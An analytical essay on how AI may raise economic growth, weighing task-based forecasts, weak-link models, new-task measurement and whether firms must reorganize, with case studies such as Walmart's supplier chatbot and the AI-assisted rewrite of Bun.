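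This method gives a higher figure partly because it counts more. Productivity in the 1920s rose with assembly lines, new products, extra machinery and anything else that went well in that decade. The task formula counts only savings on existing tasks, and because it measures TFP, it excludes what workers gain from having more equipment. The difference between 1.3 and 0.68 is not a measure of what reorganization and new tasks contribute, because the two figures measure different things and the uncertainty in the task estimate alone is larger than the difference. The parallel also assumes the fourth premise of the rival argument, that AI is like electricity, so it can't be evidence for that premise.

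The long-run growth record is a reason for caution about adding such a boost to the existing trend. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, suggests that the economy may have needed all of these inventions just to keep up that pace. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still leave the growth rate unchanged.

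Another forecast, by Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors, projects AI's contribution to labour productivity growth from recent spending on software, research and other intangible assets. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation* gives their central estimate as up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Research spending includes spending on new products, so this method can in principle pick up work that a task list misses, though it can't show what the work is.

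Aghion and Bunel called their task estimate of 0.68 a lower bound because it leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas. They also said that a lack of competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gain. In a later article with Xavier Jaravel, they reported that French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 tended to have higher employment and sales, and took this as a sign that AI helps firms "expand the scope of their business". That is close to the rival argument, but sales figures do not show whether the firms took on work they had never done.

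US productivity growth has picked up since these forecasts were made. Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that it reached about 2.7 percent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 percent a year over the previous decade. Economists disagree about AI's part in this, and Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that AI's main effect on productivity has probably yet to come.

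### Weak links

Hulten's theorem holds for small improvements, and AI might make some tasks almost free. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti worked out what would happen then. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe an economy whose output $Y$ depends on the amounts $Y_i$ of many tasks:

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

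Here $\alpha_i$ is the importance of task $i$, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$ below 1, which makes every task essential. They call the scarce tasks weak links because those tasks limit output no matter how plentiful the others become.

With $\sigma$ below 1 the exponent is negative. If machines can perform some group of tasks without limit, $Y_i$ goes to infinity for those tasks and their terms in the sum shrink to zero. Before that, the terms made up a fraction $s$ of the sum, where $s$ is the group's share of total costs, so a fraction $1-s$ remains. Solving for output gives

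$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With $\sigma = 1/2$ the exponent is 1, so perfect and unlimited software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. At this value of $\sigma$ the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, like the skills in Imas and colleagues' toy firm. The effect is similar to that of speeding up part of a journey. If one stretch of road takes 2 percent of the travel time, crossing it instantly would shorten the trip by only 2 percent.

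Jones and Tonetti also considered AI that does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. They took this work to be a third of GDP. The gains depend strongly on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from perfect software (2% of GDP) | Gain from perfect cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
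| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In March they changed it to 0.3, which cut the gain from cognitive work by more than half. They have some evidence that the elasticity is below 1. The January version pointed out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. This is also mild evidence against the rival argument, because if firms had kept finding valuable new uses for computers, they might have spent a growing share of income on them as the price fell.

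The formula also assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same, so the people and machines that AI replaces do nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, the exponent would become $1/(1-\sigma)$. Perfect software would then add about 4 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Perfect cognitive work would add about 78 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, instead of 19, so most of its gain would depend on what the displaced workers did next.

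### What weak links imply for new tasks

The weak-link result supports part of the rival argument. If free and perfect software adds only a few percent, making today's tasks cheaper a few at a time cannot produce a boom, so a large gain must come from somewhere else. Conversable Economist also lists organizational change as a possible limit on growth. This is close to the third premise, that firms have to reorganize first.

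But new work needs scarce inputs too. The home monitoring service is of little use unless a nurse can visit when the alarm sounds, and the number of nurses is limited. Jones and Tonetti go further and write that in their model adding new tasks "could easily reduce output". Every task in the model is necessary for producing anything, so a new one is another requirement that firms have to staff, like an extra safety inspection. This describes new products poorly, because customers can ignore a product they don't want. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which people value variety and new goods bring new tasks, but left it out because it made the model much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

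Some new tasks get around a bottleneck. At Walmart, the scarce input was human buyers' time, and the chatbot could negotiate with small suppliers without using any of it. A new task like this can be worth far more than its share of costs. The weak-link model is therefore a reason to doubt that new tasks in general will bring large gains, but not to doubt the ones that replace a scarce input.

The model also allows for large gains without any new tasks, provided that AI takes over nearly all the existing ones. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines perform the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, perfect automation of 95 percent of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but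 incomes become infinite around 2060 if the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Someone who expects AI to remove nearly all of them soon can predict a boom without assuming any new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's account of the past seems to contradict the rival argument's second premise, that most gains from earlier technologies came from new work, but their method could hardly have produced a different result because it covered only tasks that each industry already performed in 1950. They had ChatGPT list these tasks and judge when machines took each one over. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87 percent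 of its TFP growth up to 2023. On this account, growth came from machines taking over tasks that people had always done. A tractor with satellite guidance, for example, is a new way to till the soil, which farmers once did by hand.

The part of TFP growth that automation doesn't explain could still include gains from new products, along with gains from people getting better at their work. Jones and Tonetti estimate this remainder at no more than −0.1 percent a year, which leaves almost no room for new products unless something else was lowering productivity. But the figure depends on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation proceeded. If automation proceeded half as fast, the remainder could be as high as 1.1 percent a year, out of total TFP growth of 1.2 percent.

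## What counts as a new task

Jones and Tonetti counted the tractor with satellite guidance as a new way to do an existing task, tilling the soil. A more detailed description of farm work could include programming the tractor's route, a task no farmer had in 1950. The share of work that counts as new can range from none to almost all, depending on how detailed the descriptions are. Anyone who claims that most gains come from new tasks therefore needs a rule for counting them.

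One rule is that a task is new if it produces something the people in question did not produce before. A faster or cheaper way to produce an old output is not a new task. By this rule, the guided tractor does old work because the output is still tilled soil. Walmart's negotiated deals with small suppliers are new because those suppliers previously signed a standard form. People can still disagree about whether two outputs are the same, but outsiders can observe what a firm delivers more easily than how its staff spend the day.

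### New to the worker, the firm or the economy

A task is new to a worker who has never done it, even if a colleague does it every day. An accountant who takes over writing the company's press releases has a new task, but the company does not. A task is new to a firm if nobody there has done it before, as when a hospital that used to send blood samples out for testing opens its own laboratory.

A task is new to the economy if nobody anywhere has done it before. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the next one.

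These distinctions affect how much the growth forecasts leave out. The rival argument's second premise covers tasks that are new to the firm, but a forecast like Acemoglu's gives a task no weight only if it is new to the economy. When the hospital opens its laboratory, blood testing already has a share of GDP and a place in O\*NET under some other employer's staff. Many tasks fall between the two categories because a few firms already do them on a small scale. Such a task has a tiny share of GDP, so the formula predicts a tiny gain from it, even if AI is about to make it worthwhile for thousands of firms.

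### New tasks and the demand for labour

Acemoglu's growth estimate leaves out new tasks, but they are central to an earlier model he built with the economist Pascual Restrepo in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In that model, a new task is a new version of an existing task, and labour has a comparative advantage in the new version, meaning that people are more productive relative to machines in it than in other tasks.

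The tasks lie on a line from $N-1$ to $N$, in order of how well people do them relative to machines. Machines do everything up to a point $I$, and people do the rest. Automation moves $I$ to the right. Inventing a new task moves $N$ to the right, and the oldest task drops off the other end, so the length of the line never changes. In the simplest version, where the economy spends equally on every task, labour's share of income is

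$$\text{labour share} = N - I$$

When $N = 1$ and $I = 0.4$, workers earn 60 percent of income. If automation raises $I$ to 0.5, their share falls to 50 percent. With the same number of workers, wages then fall unless output rises by at least a fifth, because workers' half of the new output has to match their 60 percent of the old. If inventors then add new tasks until $N$ is 1.1, workers' share returns to 60 percent.

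Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. In their framework, new tasks always raise both labour's share of income and the demand for labour. They used industry data to estimate the strength of the effect, and attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement by machines (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

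In the model, new tasks can be expected after a burst of automation because automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, which makes it cheaper and more profitable to invent work for people. In a short brief on the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) noted that this force was not guaranteed to be strong enough.

The rival argument uses "new task" more broadly than the model, which defines a new task as new to the economy and assumes that people do it. Walmart's chatbot produces deals that nobody made before, but a machine does the bargaining, so the chatbot would do little for labour's share of income. Someone could therefore accept that new tasks will bring most of AI's gains and still doubt that they will bring many jobs. The model also leaves out reorganization, since firms can start doing a task once someone has invented it.

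### Counting new work from job titles

Autor and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure work that is new to the economy. The US census lets people describe their job in their own words, and coders match each answer to an index of about 35,000 occupational titles. When coders repeatedly find a title that fits no entry, they report it to managers, who add it if it is distinct and common enough. Using a method of the economist Jeffrey Lin, Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and kept the additions that seemed to reflect new work. They excluded rewordings such as "Software applications developer", because "Software developer" was already in the index. The additions they kept include airplane designers and tattooers in 1950, conference planners in 1990 and wind turbine technicians in 2010.

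By one estimate, about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs. Until 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid production and clerical occupations. Since then, it has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" compares the text of US patents with two descriptions of each occupation, one of its output and one of its workers' duties. It classes patents that resemble the output as augmentation and patents that resemble the duties as automation. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the output of beauty workers, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matched the duties of laundry workers. New job titles appeared in occupations with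 many augmentation patents, while automation patents did not predict them. The result was the same when the paper used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to separate cause from coincidence. Demand also mattered, since new titles appeared more slowly in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports.

This supports the rival argument on one point. If automation does not predict where new work appears, a list of tasks AI can automate is a poor guide to it. But the patents and titles don't show whether employers had to reorganize first.

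To estimate the 60 percent figure, Autor and colleagues assumed that workers are spread evenly over an occupation's titles, because the Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each one. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and it employs a million people, they assign 300,000 of them to new work. They checked this assumption against the original answers to the 1940 census and found that the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one. The method may therefore overstate new work in occupations with many new titles.

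Titles also enter the index late. "Airplane designer" appeared four decades after the Wrights' answer, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010, although people had done all three jobs for years. The index also cannot show how much work has disappeared, because the Bureau does not systematically remove extinct titles.

More basically, a job title is not a task. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that new work is often a new specialty within an existing activity, or a niche such as nail care that has grown, and only rarely a new kind of human endeavour. Sommeliers, for example, recommend wine, as waiters did long before 2010. Job titles also miss new tasks within existing jobs, since a museum events officer who starts sending schools their own tours keeps the same title. Nor do they capture work that only machines do, which Autor and colleagues say they have no means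 of measuring.

The estimate covers 78 years. Even if it is roughly right, a steady pace would mean that about 11 percent of employment moves out of existing titles each decade. Leaving that out of a ten-year forecast is a serious omission, but a much smaller one than 60 percent.

### A test for dependence on reorganization

A new task is reorganization-dependent if the firm could not get the benefit by adding the task to an existing job and leaving everything else unchanged. Job titles cannot show whether a firm had to change before anyone could do the new work.

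Adding a task slightly changes who does what, but this must not count as reorganization. Otherwise every new task would depend on reorganization by definition, and the third premise would be trivially true. Buying software or training the worker does not count either. Reorganization means changing other people's work and decisions, the order in which work moves between them, or what the firm sells. The test has to include the benefit because an employee can calculate almost anything at their desk, but the result is worthless if nobody is allowed to act on it.

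Suppose a wholesaler supplies 2,000 restaurants on credit and reviews once a year how much each may owe. Software could now use orders and payments to estimate every night how much each restaurant can safely owe. The wholesaler could then accept a large order from a reliable customer before a holiday and stop deliveries to one running out of cash. A finance analyst could start running the calculation tomorrow, but sales can object to any cut that might lose a customer, and legal has to approve each change in terms. If finance, sales and legal take two days each, every new limit is six days old when it takes effect. The calculation is worthwhile only if all three departments give one team the right to set limits, perhaps within agreed bounds, so the task is reorganization-dependent.

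Setting credit limits daily instead of yearly could count as a new task for the wholesaler, because a daily limit determines whether today's order leaves the warehouse, while a yearly one records how far the firm trusts a customer. It could also count as the same task done more often. This is a close call, and many real cases will be as close.

The same task may need no reorganization in another firm. The owner of a small wholesaler who already decides alone on sales, credit and terms could start it the next day. Whether a task requires reorganization depends on who makes the decisions in a particular firm, so nobody can draw up one national list of tasks that do, the way O\*NET lists the tasks of occupations.

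### Checking AI output

A caseworker who used to write letters and now checks letters drafted by AI has a task that is new to them. But the public receives the same letters, so the office has no new output, and checking is better described as a step in the old task. Checking usually passes the test, since a manager can add it to the caseworker's job without changing anyone else's.

A study of the British Civil Service suggests that checking could make up most of the "new" work if organizations redesign jobs one at a time. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 advertised roles that had high average exposure to AI and a mix of more and less exposed tasks. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each job description and task list, but no exposure scores. To make each role more productive, Claude replaced every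 task it judged that AI could now do with a new one, and proposed extra work to fill any time this freed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B then scored the tasks from 0 to 1 by how much of the work current AI systems could do.

| Group of tasks | Average exposure score |
|---|---|
| Original tasks that Claude kept | 0.411 |
| Original tasks that Claude removed | 0.599 |
| Tasks written to replace them | 0.517 |
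| Extra work to fill the freed time | 0.550 |
| Extra work when told to avoid what AI already does well | 0.468 |

Claude replaced about 12 percent of all tasks, and 66 percent of the replacements explicitly consisted of reviewing, validating or checking AI output. In one human resources role, for example, Claude replaced producing regular staff reports, which took about 11 hours a week, with reviewing AI-generated reports, which took under 4. It filled the freed hours with tasks such as a weekly audit of data quality.

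The fall from 0.599 to 0.517 is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude mostly removed tasks that were among the most exposed in their role, so almost any replacement would have scored lower. The scoring model was also given only the wording, and a task described as "reviewing" may score lower than the same work described as "producing". Weighted by working time, the roles' average exposure barely moved, from 0.456 to 0.447. No manager or civil servant checked the redesigns, and the Civil Service has not carried them out. The size of the fall also depends on which model writes the replacements. In a pilot with 100 roles, in which the redesigning model was given the scores, Claude's replacements scored 0.161 lower than the tasks they replaced, and GPT-OSS-120B's only 0.012 lower.

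The more important limit for the rival argument is that each role stayed fixed. Every new task had to fit into an existing job, so the exercise could not have produced a task that depends on reorganization. Ledingham and colleagues, who also studied changes in job postings, then let work move between roles in 80 teams, each of which had to lose one post. This time Claude Opus 5.5 redesigned the roles. It merged many of them, cutting their number from 603 to 496, but 39 percent of the tasks it added were still about checking automated output or handling exceptions. Moving work between roles did not by itself lead to a different kind of work, perhaps because Claude was filling spare hours in teams whose purpose had not changed.

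### A marketer who writes code

When a marketer uses AI to write code, the task is new to the marketer but not to the economy, and usually not to the firm. In a February 2026 paper summarized by Conversable Economist, Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson give a reason to expect more workers to take on tasks that are new to them. They compare AI with a doctor's stethoscope or a builder's laser level, which do not need to be perfect to be useful because they help experts and "extend their expertise to places it could not go unassisted."

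Where the code runs determines whether the task depends on reorganization. If the marketer writes a script that sorts last month's survey answers, nobody else has to change anything. If the code runs on the company's website and reads the customer database, the marketer can judge whether the page suits the campaign but probably not whether it exposes private data. An engineer then has to review the code, and the company has to decide who may publish code and who is responsible when it fails.

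### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a widely used program that runs and packages JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes rebuilding it. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which developers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it, during which they could not fix bugs or add features, and he writes that "we never would've done that."

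In May 2026 Sumner rewrote Bun in another language in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to map one language onto the other, then set up a series of automated loops that ran about 64 copies of Claude at once at the peak. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first one's reasoning. The first complete draft did not work at all, and at one stage the compiler reported some 16,000 errors. When the copies kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. To check whether the new version behaved like the old one, Sumner used Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in.

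The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, since fixed, and corrected 128 bugs in the old version. Sumner, who made the estimate of three engineer-years, works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. But Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June, according to Sumner, and the software developer Simon Willison found supporting evidence in an installed copy (Willison 2026).

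Rewriting all of Bun in another language was new to the firm in the same way as Walmart's small-supplier deals, because the team had never done it and would not have ordered the work at the old price. Translating a program was not new to the economy, or even to Sumner, who had begun Bun by translating another project's code by hand. A study of time saved would put the gain from AI at three engineer-years. That is too high, because the team would not have paid for three engineer-years of work, so the rewrite must have been worth less than that to them. The gain is that smaller value minus the cost of the AI.

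The rewrite also passes the test. Sumner's work changed from writing code to supervising it, but Bun remained the same product with the same structure and tests, and the account mentions no change in anyone else's job or authority. It probably helped that Sumner, as the project's founder, could decide to go ahead.

### The word "only" in the third premise

These cases count against the third premise, that firms could do the new work only after they had reorganized. Checking AI output and writing small scripts are new to the workers who take them on, and the Bun rewrite was new to the firm. None of them had to wait for reorganization, so "only" is too strong for AI. The evidence could support a weaker premise, that some of the most valuable new work has to wait. In that case, part of the effect of new tasks would arrive as soon as firms adopted AI, and economists could follow that part through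 sales and usage.

A defender of the premise can answer that the cases come from a biased sample. Tasks that need no reorganization appear first, so any collection of examples from 2026 will contain too many of them. The wholesaler is an invented example partly because a firm that has not reorganized has no daily credit limits to study. This answer is reasonable, but the evidence would look the same if the delayed tasks never arrived or turned out to be worth little.

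There is little research to settle the matter. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of lecture slides, the MIT economist Autor lists how many new tasks AI will create, and how quickly, among the open questions. He notes that history suggests organizations must change to adopt new technologies. But on whether this holds for AI, he writes that "we know almost nothing about this so far", because research and theory still focus on individual workers.

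## Using AI for one task versus redesigning a whole process

Autor complains that research still focuses on individual workers, but Bresnahan's work on AI is an exception. His 2021 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects*, is about whole systems of production. At the time, companies were using AI on a large scale to match consumers with products and to run user interfaces. Bresnahan wrote that these uses already brought in hundreds of billions of dollars and that none of them involved a machine taking over a task from a person. Where machines did replace people, the replacement happened at the level of the system.

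In task-level substitution, a machine takes over one step and the rest of the process stays the same, as when software sorts the letters that a clerk used to sort. In system-level substitution, customers or firms switch to an entirely different production process that needs fewer people. The clerk may lose their job either way, but in the second case a machine may not have taken over any of the clerk's tasks.

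### Choosing what to show each visitor

Amazon's website shows each visitor a few products that its software predicts the visitor will buy. Suppose an online shop has a million visits an hour, and an employee could choose products for one visitor in ten seconds. The shop would need about 2,800 people working around the clock. No retailer would pay for that, so the realistic alternative to the software is to show everyone the same bestsellers.

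This work would have had no exposure score, because a score is an average over the tasks people do in an occupation and nobody did this one. The closest match in O\*NET is recommending merchandise, which it lists among the tasks of retail salespeople. A rater could have judged whether software would halve the time that takes, but the rating would have covered only conversations in the shop. The larger threat to the salesperson was that customers would stop coming in. If they do, the shop closes and the recommending, shelf-filling and till work all go at once, even though none of it has been automated. According to Bresnahan's chapter, system-level substitution depends at least as much on what customers get as on what it costs.

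The University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans give a similar account of advertising in *AI could fundamentally change the way systems are built...if we let it*, an excerpt from their book *Power and Prediction*. American television networks showed eight minutes of advertisements in every half hour, so writers made every programme 22 or 44 minutes long, with pauses for the advertisements. An AI that predicts which advertisement will appeal to each viewer is worth little to such a network, because all its viewers see the same thing. The same AI is worth far more on YouTube, where each viewer can see a different video and a different advertisement. It also helps viewers find videos of any length, so the people who make them don't have to follow the 22-minute format.

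These cases are good evidence for the rival argument's second premise, that the gains come from work firms had not been doing. But the revenue of these businesses overstates what AI added to the economy. Some of the advertising money would otherwise have gone to newspapers and television, and shoppers were moving online before modern AI improved the recommendations. Bresnahan told the Technology Policy Institute panel that he would not have picked predicting which advertisement someone will click as the problem to work on to increase growth; companies started there because it was the most profitable.

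### The cost of a mistake

It also helped that mistakes in these uses do little harm. Modern AI is statistical, Bresnahan said on the panel, so it will sometimes be wrong. If Amazon shows someone four products they don't want, "your choice comes in and cleans up the mistake." But when Facebook's software wrongly passes an offensive post, users may leave. *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) reports Bresnahan's view that this is why Amazon can leave its recommendations to software, while Facebook pays thousands of people to moderate posts alongside its AI.

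If software is right 95 percent of the time, it pays only when a mistake costs less than 19 times what a correct decision earns, because there are 19 correct decisions for every mistake. At 99.9 percent, the limit is 999 times. A firm can therefore wait for more accurate software or find a way to make each mistake cheaper.

Bresnahan argued that reducing the cost of mistakes takes "real invention" outside targeted advertising and low-price retail. Carol Corrado gave the panel an example from customer service, where companies feed a product's manuals into a language model that uses them to answer customers' questions. When the model finds no answer, it tells the customer so and passes them to an expert. Walmart similarly reduced the cost of mistakes by setting limits in advance and starting with small suppliers, where a poor deal costs little.

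This is the co-invention described earlier, and its cost varies from firm to firm. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb review the evidence from earlier technologies in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. In a study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000, those in big cities were more likely to have advanced internet systems, such as software for managing customer relationships. Email and web browsing, which need little expertise, were slightly more common in smaller places. The usual explanation is that cities have more people who can co-invent. Co-invention can fail as well as take a long time. Hospitals that adopted electronic records without many health IT workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years later, and little benefit.

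One objection to Bresnahan's argument is that his cases come from very few companies, and he agrees. In August 2024 he described commercial AI as "extremely deep and extremely narrow", with stunning applications in a couple of dozen companies. About 6 percent of American firms had an AI application that management had heard of, and in the rest someone might be experimenting with a language model. The chapter also predicted that the largest effects would be in a narrow range of industries, mainly the mass production, distribution and marketing of consumer goods. If that is right, the cases show how much AI can be worth in one kind of business but little about its value to a builder or a law firm.

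The same cases also fit poorly with the third premise, that firms must reorganize before they can take on the new work. In his 2024 article, Bresnahan observed that early uses of AI succeeded where they did not require digital transformation, meaning the rebuilding of a company's operations around data and software. The Toronto economists' explanation is that Google, Facebook and Amazon already had the data and could easily change their workflows. So the most profitable new work of the 2010s came from firms that had little left to reorganize. A defender of the premise can say that these firms had done the hard part before AI arrived, and that everyone else still has to. Bresnahan's article supports this, since every path he describes toward wider use includes digital transformation. But this is an inference about firms that have not yet made large gains from AI, and the experience of the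 successful firms cannot confirm it.

### Point solutions and system solutions

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb sort uses of AI by how much else has to change. *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*, a blog post about their book, gives three categories:

- A point solution improves an existing procedure and leaves the system around it alone.
- An application solution creates a new procedure, also without changing the system.
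- A system solution improves or creates procedures by changing others that depend on them.

A bank that uses AI to spot fraudulent card payments has a point solution. The bank catches more fraud, but the work around the fraud check stays much the same. Goldfarb says in IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think* that a firm putting AI into an existing system can usually expect, at most, "what you've always done, but a little bit better."

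Application and system solutions do not exactly match old and new tasks. The Bun rewrite was new work, but it is close to an application solution because it needed no reorganization. A task that depends on reorganization needs a system solution, but a firm can also build a system solution that only does its old work better. Evidence that system solutions pay more therefore does not yet show that new tasks do.

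The economists' example of a school shows how the same AI can be worth different amounts. In Ontario, almost all children born in 2009 started first grade in 2015 and high school in 2023, and children in the same grade learn the same things. Because schools group children by age, they don't have to work out what level each child has reached. Much else depends on this rule, including training teachers for a particular grade and giving a modest amount of extra help to children who fall behind.

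Now suppose the school gets an AI that predicts what each child should learn next. Quick children move on before they are bored, and others get more practice. But a child who finishes the sixth-grade mathematics curriculum in March must either stop until the autumn or carry on with little support, because the teacher was trained to teach sixth grade. The gap between quick and slow children widens every year, so the problem is worst in the later grades.

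In the redesigned school, children still move up with their age group, for their social and physical development, but their tutors and teachers change according to what each child is working on, regardless of age. A teacher who is good with struggling readers spends all day with them, and another prepares children for mathematics competitions. The AI is the same as before, but now each child can get a teacher for whatever the AI recommends.

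The example is strong because a teacher's tasks would get the same exposure score in both schools. But the redesigned school is imaginary, so nobody has measured the difference between the two. The example also depends on an AI that only predicts. A chatbot that can explain seventh-grade mathematics to a sixth-grader supplies some of the missing teaching, so the old school would gain more from it than the economists supposed.

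### Decisions that depend on each other

Installing AI at one point can even make a firm worse off. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, show this with a retailer that has two managers, one who decides what to recommend to each customer and one who decides what to stock. The firm's return is

$$R = m(\alpha A + \gamma B) + (1-m)\,\beta A B$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the recommendation suits the customer, $B$ is 1 if the stock matches the recommendation, and each is 0 otherwise. $m$ measures how loosely the two decisions are linked. At $m = 1$ the firm earns $\alpha$ for a good recommendation and $\gamma$ for matching stock, each regardless of the other. Amazon is close to this, because a customer may buy a product that isn't ideal if it can arrive quickly. At $m = 0$ the firm earns $\beta$ if both decisions are right and nothing otherwise. StitchFix, which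 chooses clothes and posts them to customers, is like this, because customers send back what they don't like. The model assumes that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha + \gamma$, so when both decisions are right, the firm earns more if they are closely linked.

Without AI, the first manager recommends the bestseller to everyone and is right a fraction $\rho$ of the time. The second manager knows this and always has the right stock. With a perfect AI, every recommendation suits the customer, but the second manager cannot see the recommendations and keeps stocking the bestseller, so the stock is wrong whenever the AI recommends something else.

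In an invented example, $\alpha = 4$, $\gamma = 6$, $\beta = 12$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The first manager can send the second a message, at a cost of 2, whenever the recommendation is not the bestseller. That happens half the time, so messages cost 1 on average.

| | Loosely linked ($m = 1$) | Closely linked ($m = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 6 |
| AI alone | 7 | 6 |
| AI and messages | 9 | 11 |

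A retailer without AI earns the most with loose links, a return of 8. Adding only the AI lowers the return to 7, and adding only close links lowers it to 6. Adding only messages doesn't help, because without AI the recommendation never changes. A retailer that tried each change separately would reject all three, but making them together would raise its return to 11.

The result depends on the values. If $\alpha$ is 6 and $\gamma$ is 4, AI alone raises the return of a loosely linked firm from 7 to 8. That is probably closer to Amazon's position, since its software mostly recommends things already in the warehouse. So the model shows that partial adoption can lose money, but not how often it does. The model also contains no new task, because the retailer already recommended and stocked goods before adopting AI.

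Bresnahan expects AI to spread mainly among firms whose parts are already independent, and perhaps among others that loosen the links between their parts. But in the Toronto economists' model, firms with closely linked parts gain most if their managers can communicate easily.

The managers in the model want the same thing, but in real organizations better predictions can create a conflict. The Toronto economists give the example of a hospital emergency department, where doctors decide whether to test a patient for a heart attack. The definitive test, catheterization, costs about $28,000. A cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries of the heart and can insert a stent if one is blocked. A stress test costs about $4,000 but is less accurate, and a patient who fails it still needs catheterization. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used the records of 246,265 emergency visits to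 build an AI that predicted heart attacks substantially better than the doctors did.

The economists made up rough payoffs for the doctor, who cares about the patient's health and the cost of tests, and for the administration, which cares about profit.

| Choice | Doctor, 15% risk | Administration, 15% risk | Doctor, 50% risk | Administration, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | $127,500 | $0 | $75,000 | $0 |
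| Stress test first | $135,915 | $1,808 | $125,450 | $8,558 |
| Catheterization at once | $122,000 | $1,725 | $122,000 | $9,250 |

About 15 percent of the patients need treatment. At that level of risk, the doctor and the administration both prefer to start with the stress test. A better AI might split the patients into some with almost no risk and others with a 50 percent risk. For the second group, the doctor still wants the stress test first, but the administration wants to skip it. On these figures, they disagree about whether to skip the test when a patient's risk is between about 19 and 62 percent.

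The hospital administration could stop offering stress tests, and the doctor would then choose catheterization. But doctors might resist, and a regulator might get involved. The hospital may have to change its billing or liability rules to persuade the doctors, and the administration may decide that a more accurate AI is not worth the effort. In this example everyone's tasks stay the same, and the obstacle is who has the authority to decide.

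A firm's existing precautions can also hide the value of AI. In the simplest version of the 2022 model, a firm either follows a fixed rule or pays for a prediction and acts on it. Suppose a clothing chain orders the same quantity every season, which is right 80 percent of the time. It earns 10 when the order is right and nothing when it is wrong. An AI forecast that costs 1 per season would have to be right 90 percent of the time to break even. But if the chain already has outlet shops where it can sell unsold stock, so that it still earns 5 when the order is wrong, the forecast would have to be right every time to break even. A manager who only compared forecasts would miss most of the benefit, which would come from closing the outlets.

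### Does the argument apply to language models?

Bresnahan's chapter and most of the Toronto papers are about the prediction software of the 2010s. Language models can write a contract or a program, and anyone can start using one without asking the rest of the firm. Nearly half of the workers Bick and colleagues surveyed already use generative AI for their jobs, far too many for all their employers to have redesigned their operations first.

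Companies can also add language models to existing processes. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) describes how one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers put generative AI into seven parts of its service, including search and product descriptions, over six months in 2023 and 2024. The retailer displaced little or no staff or equipment, and tested each use in a randomized experiment on up to tens of millions of users.

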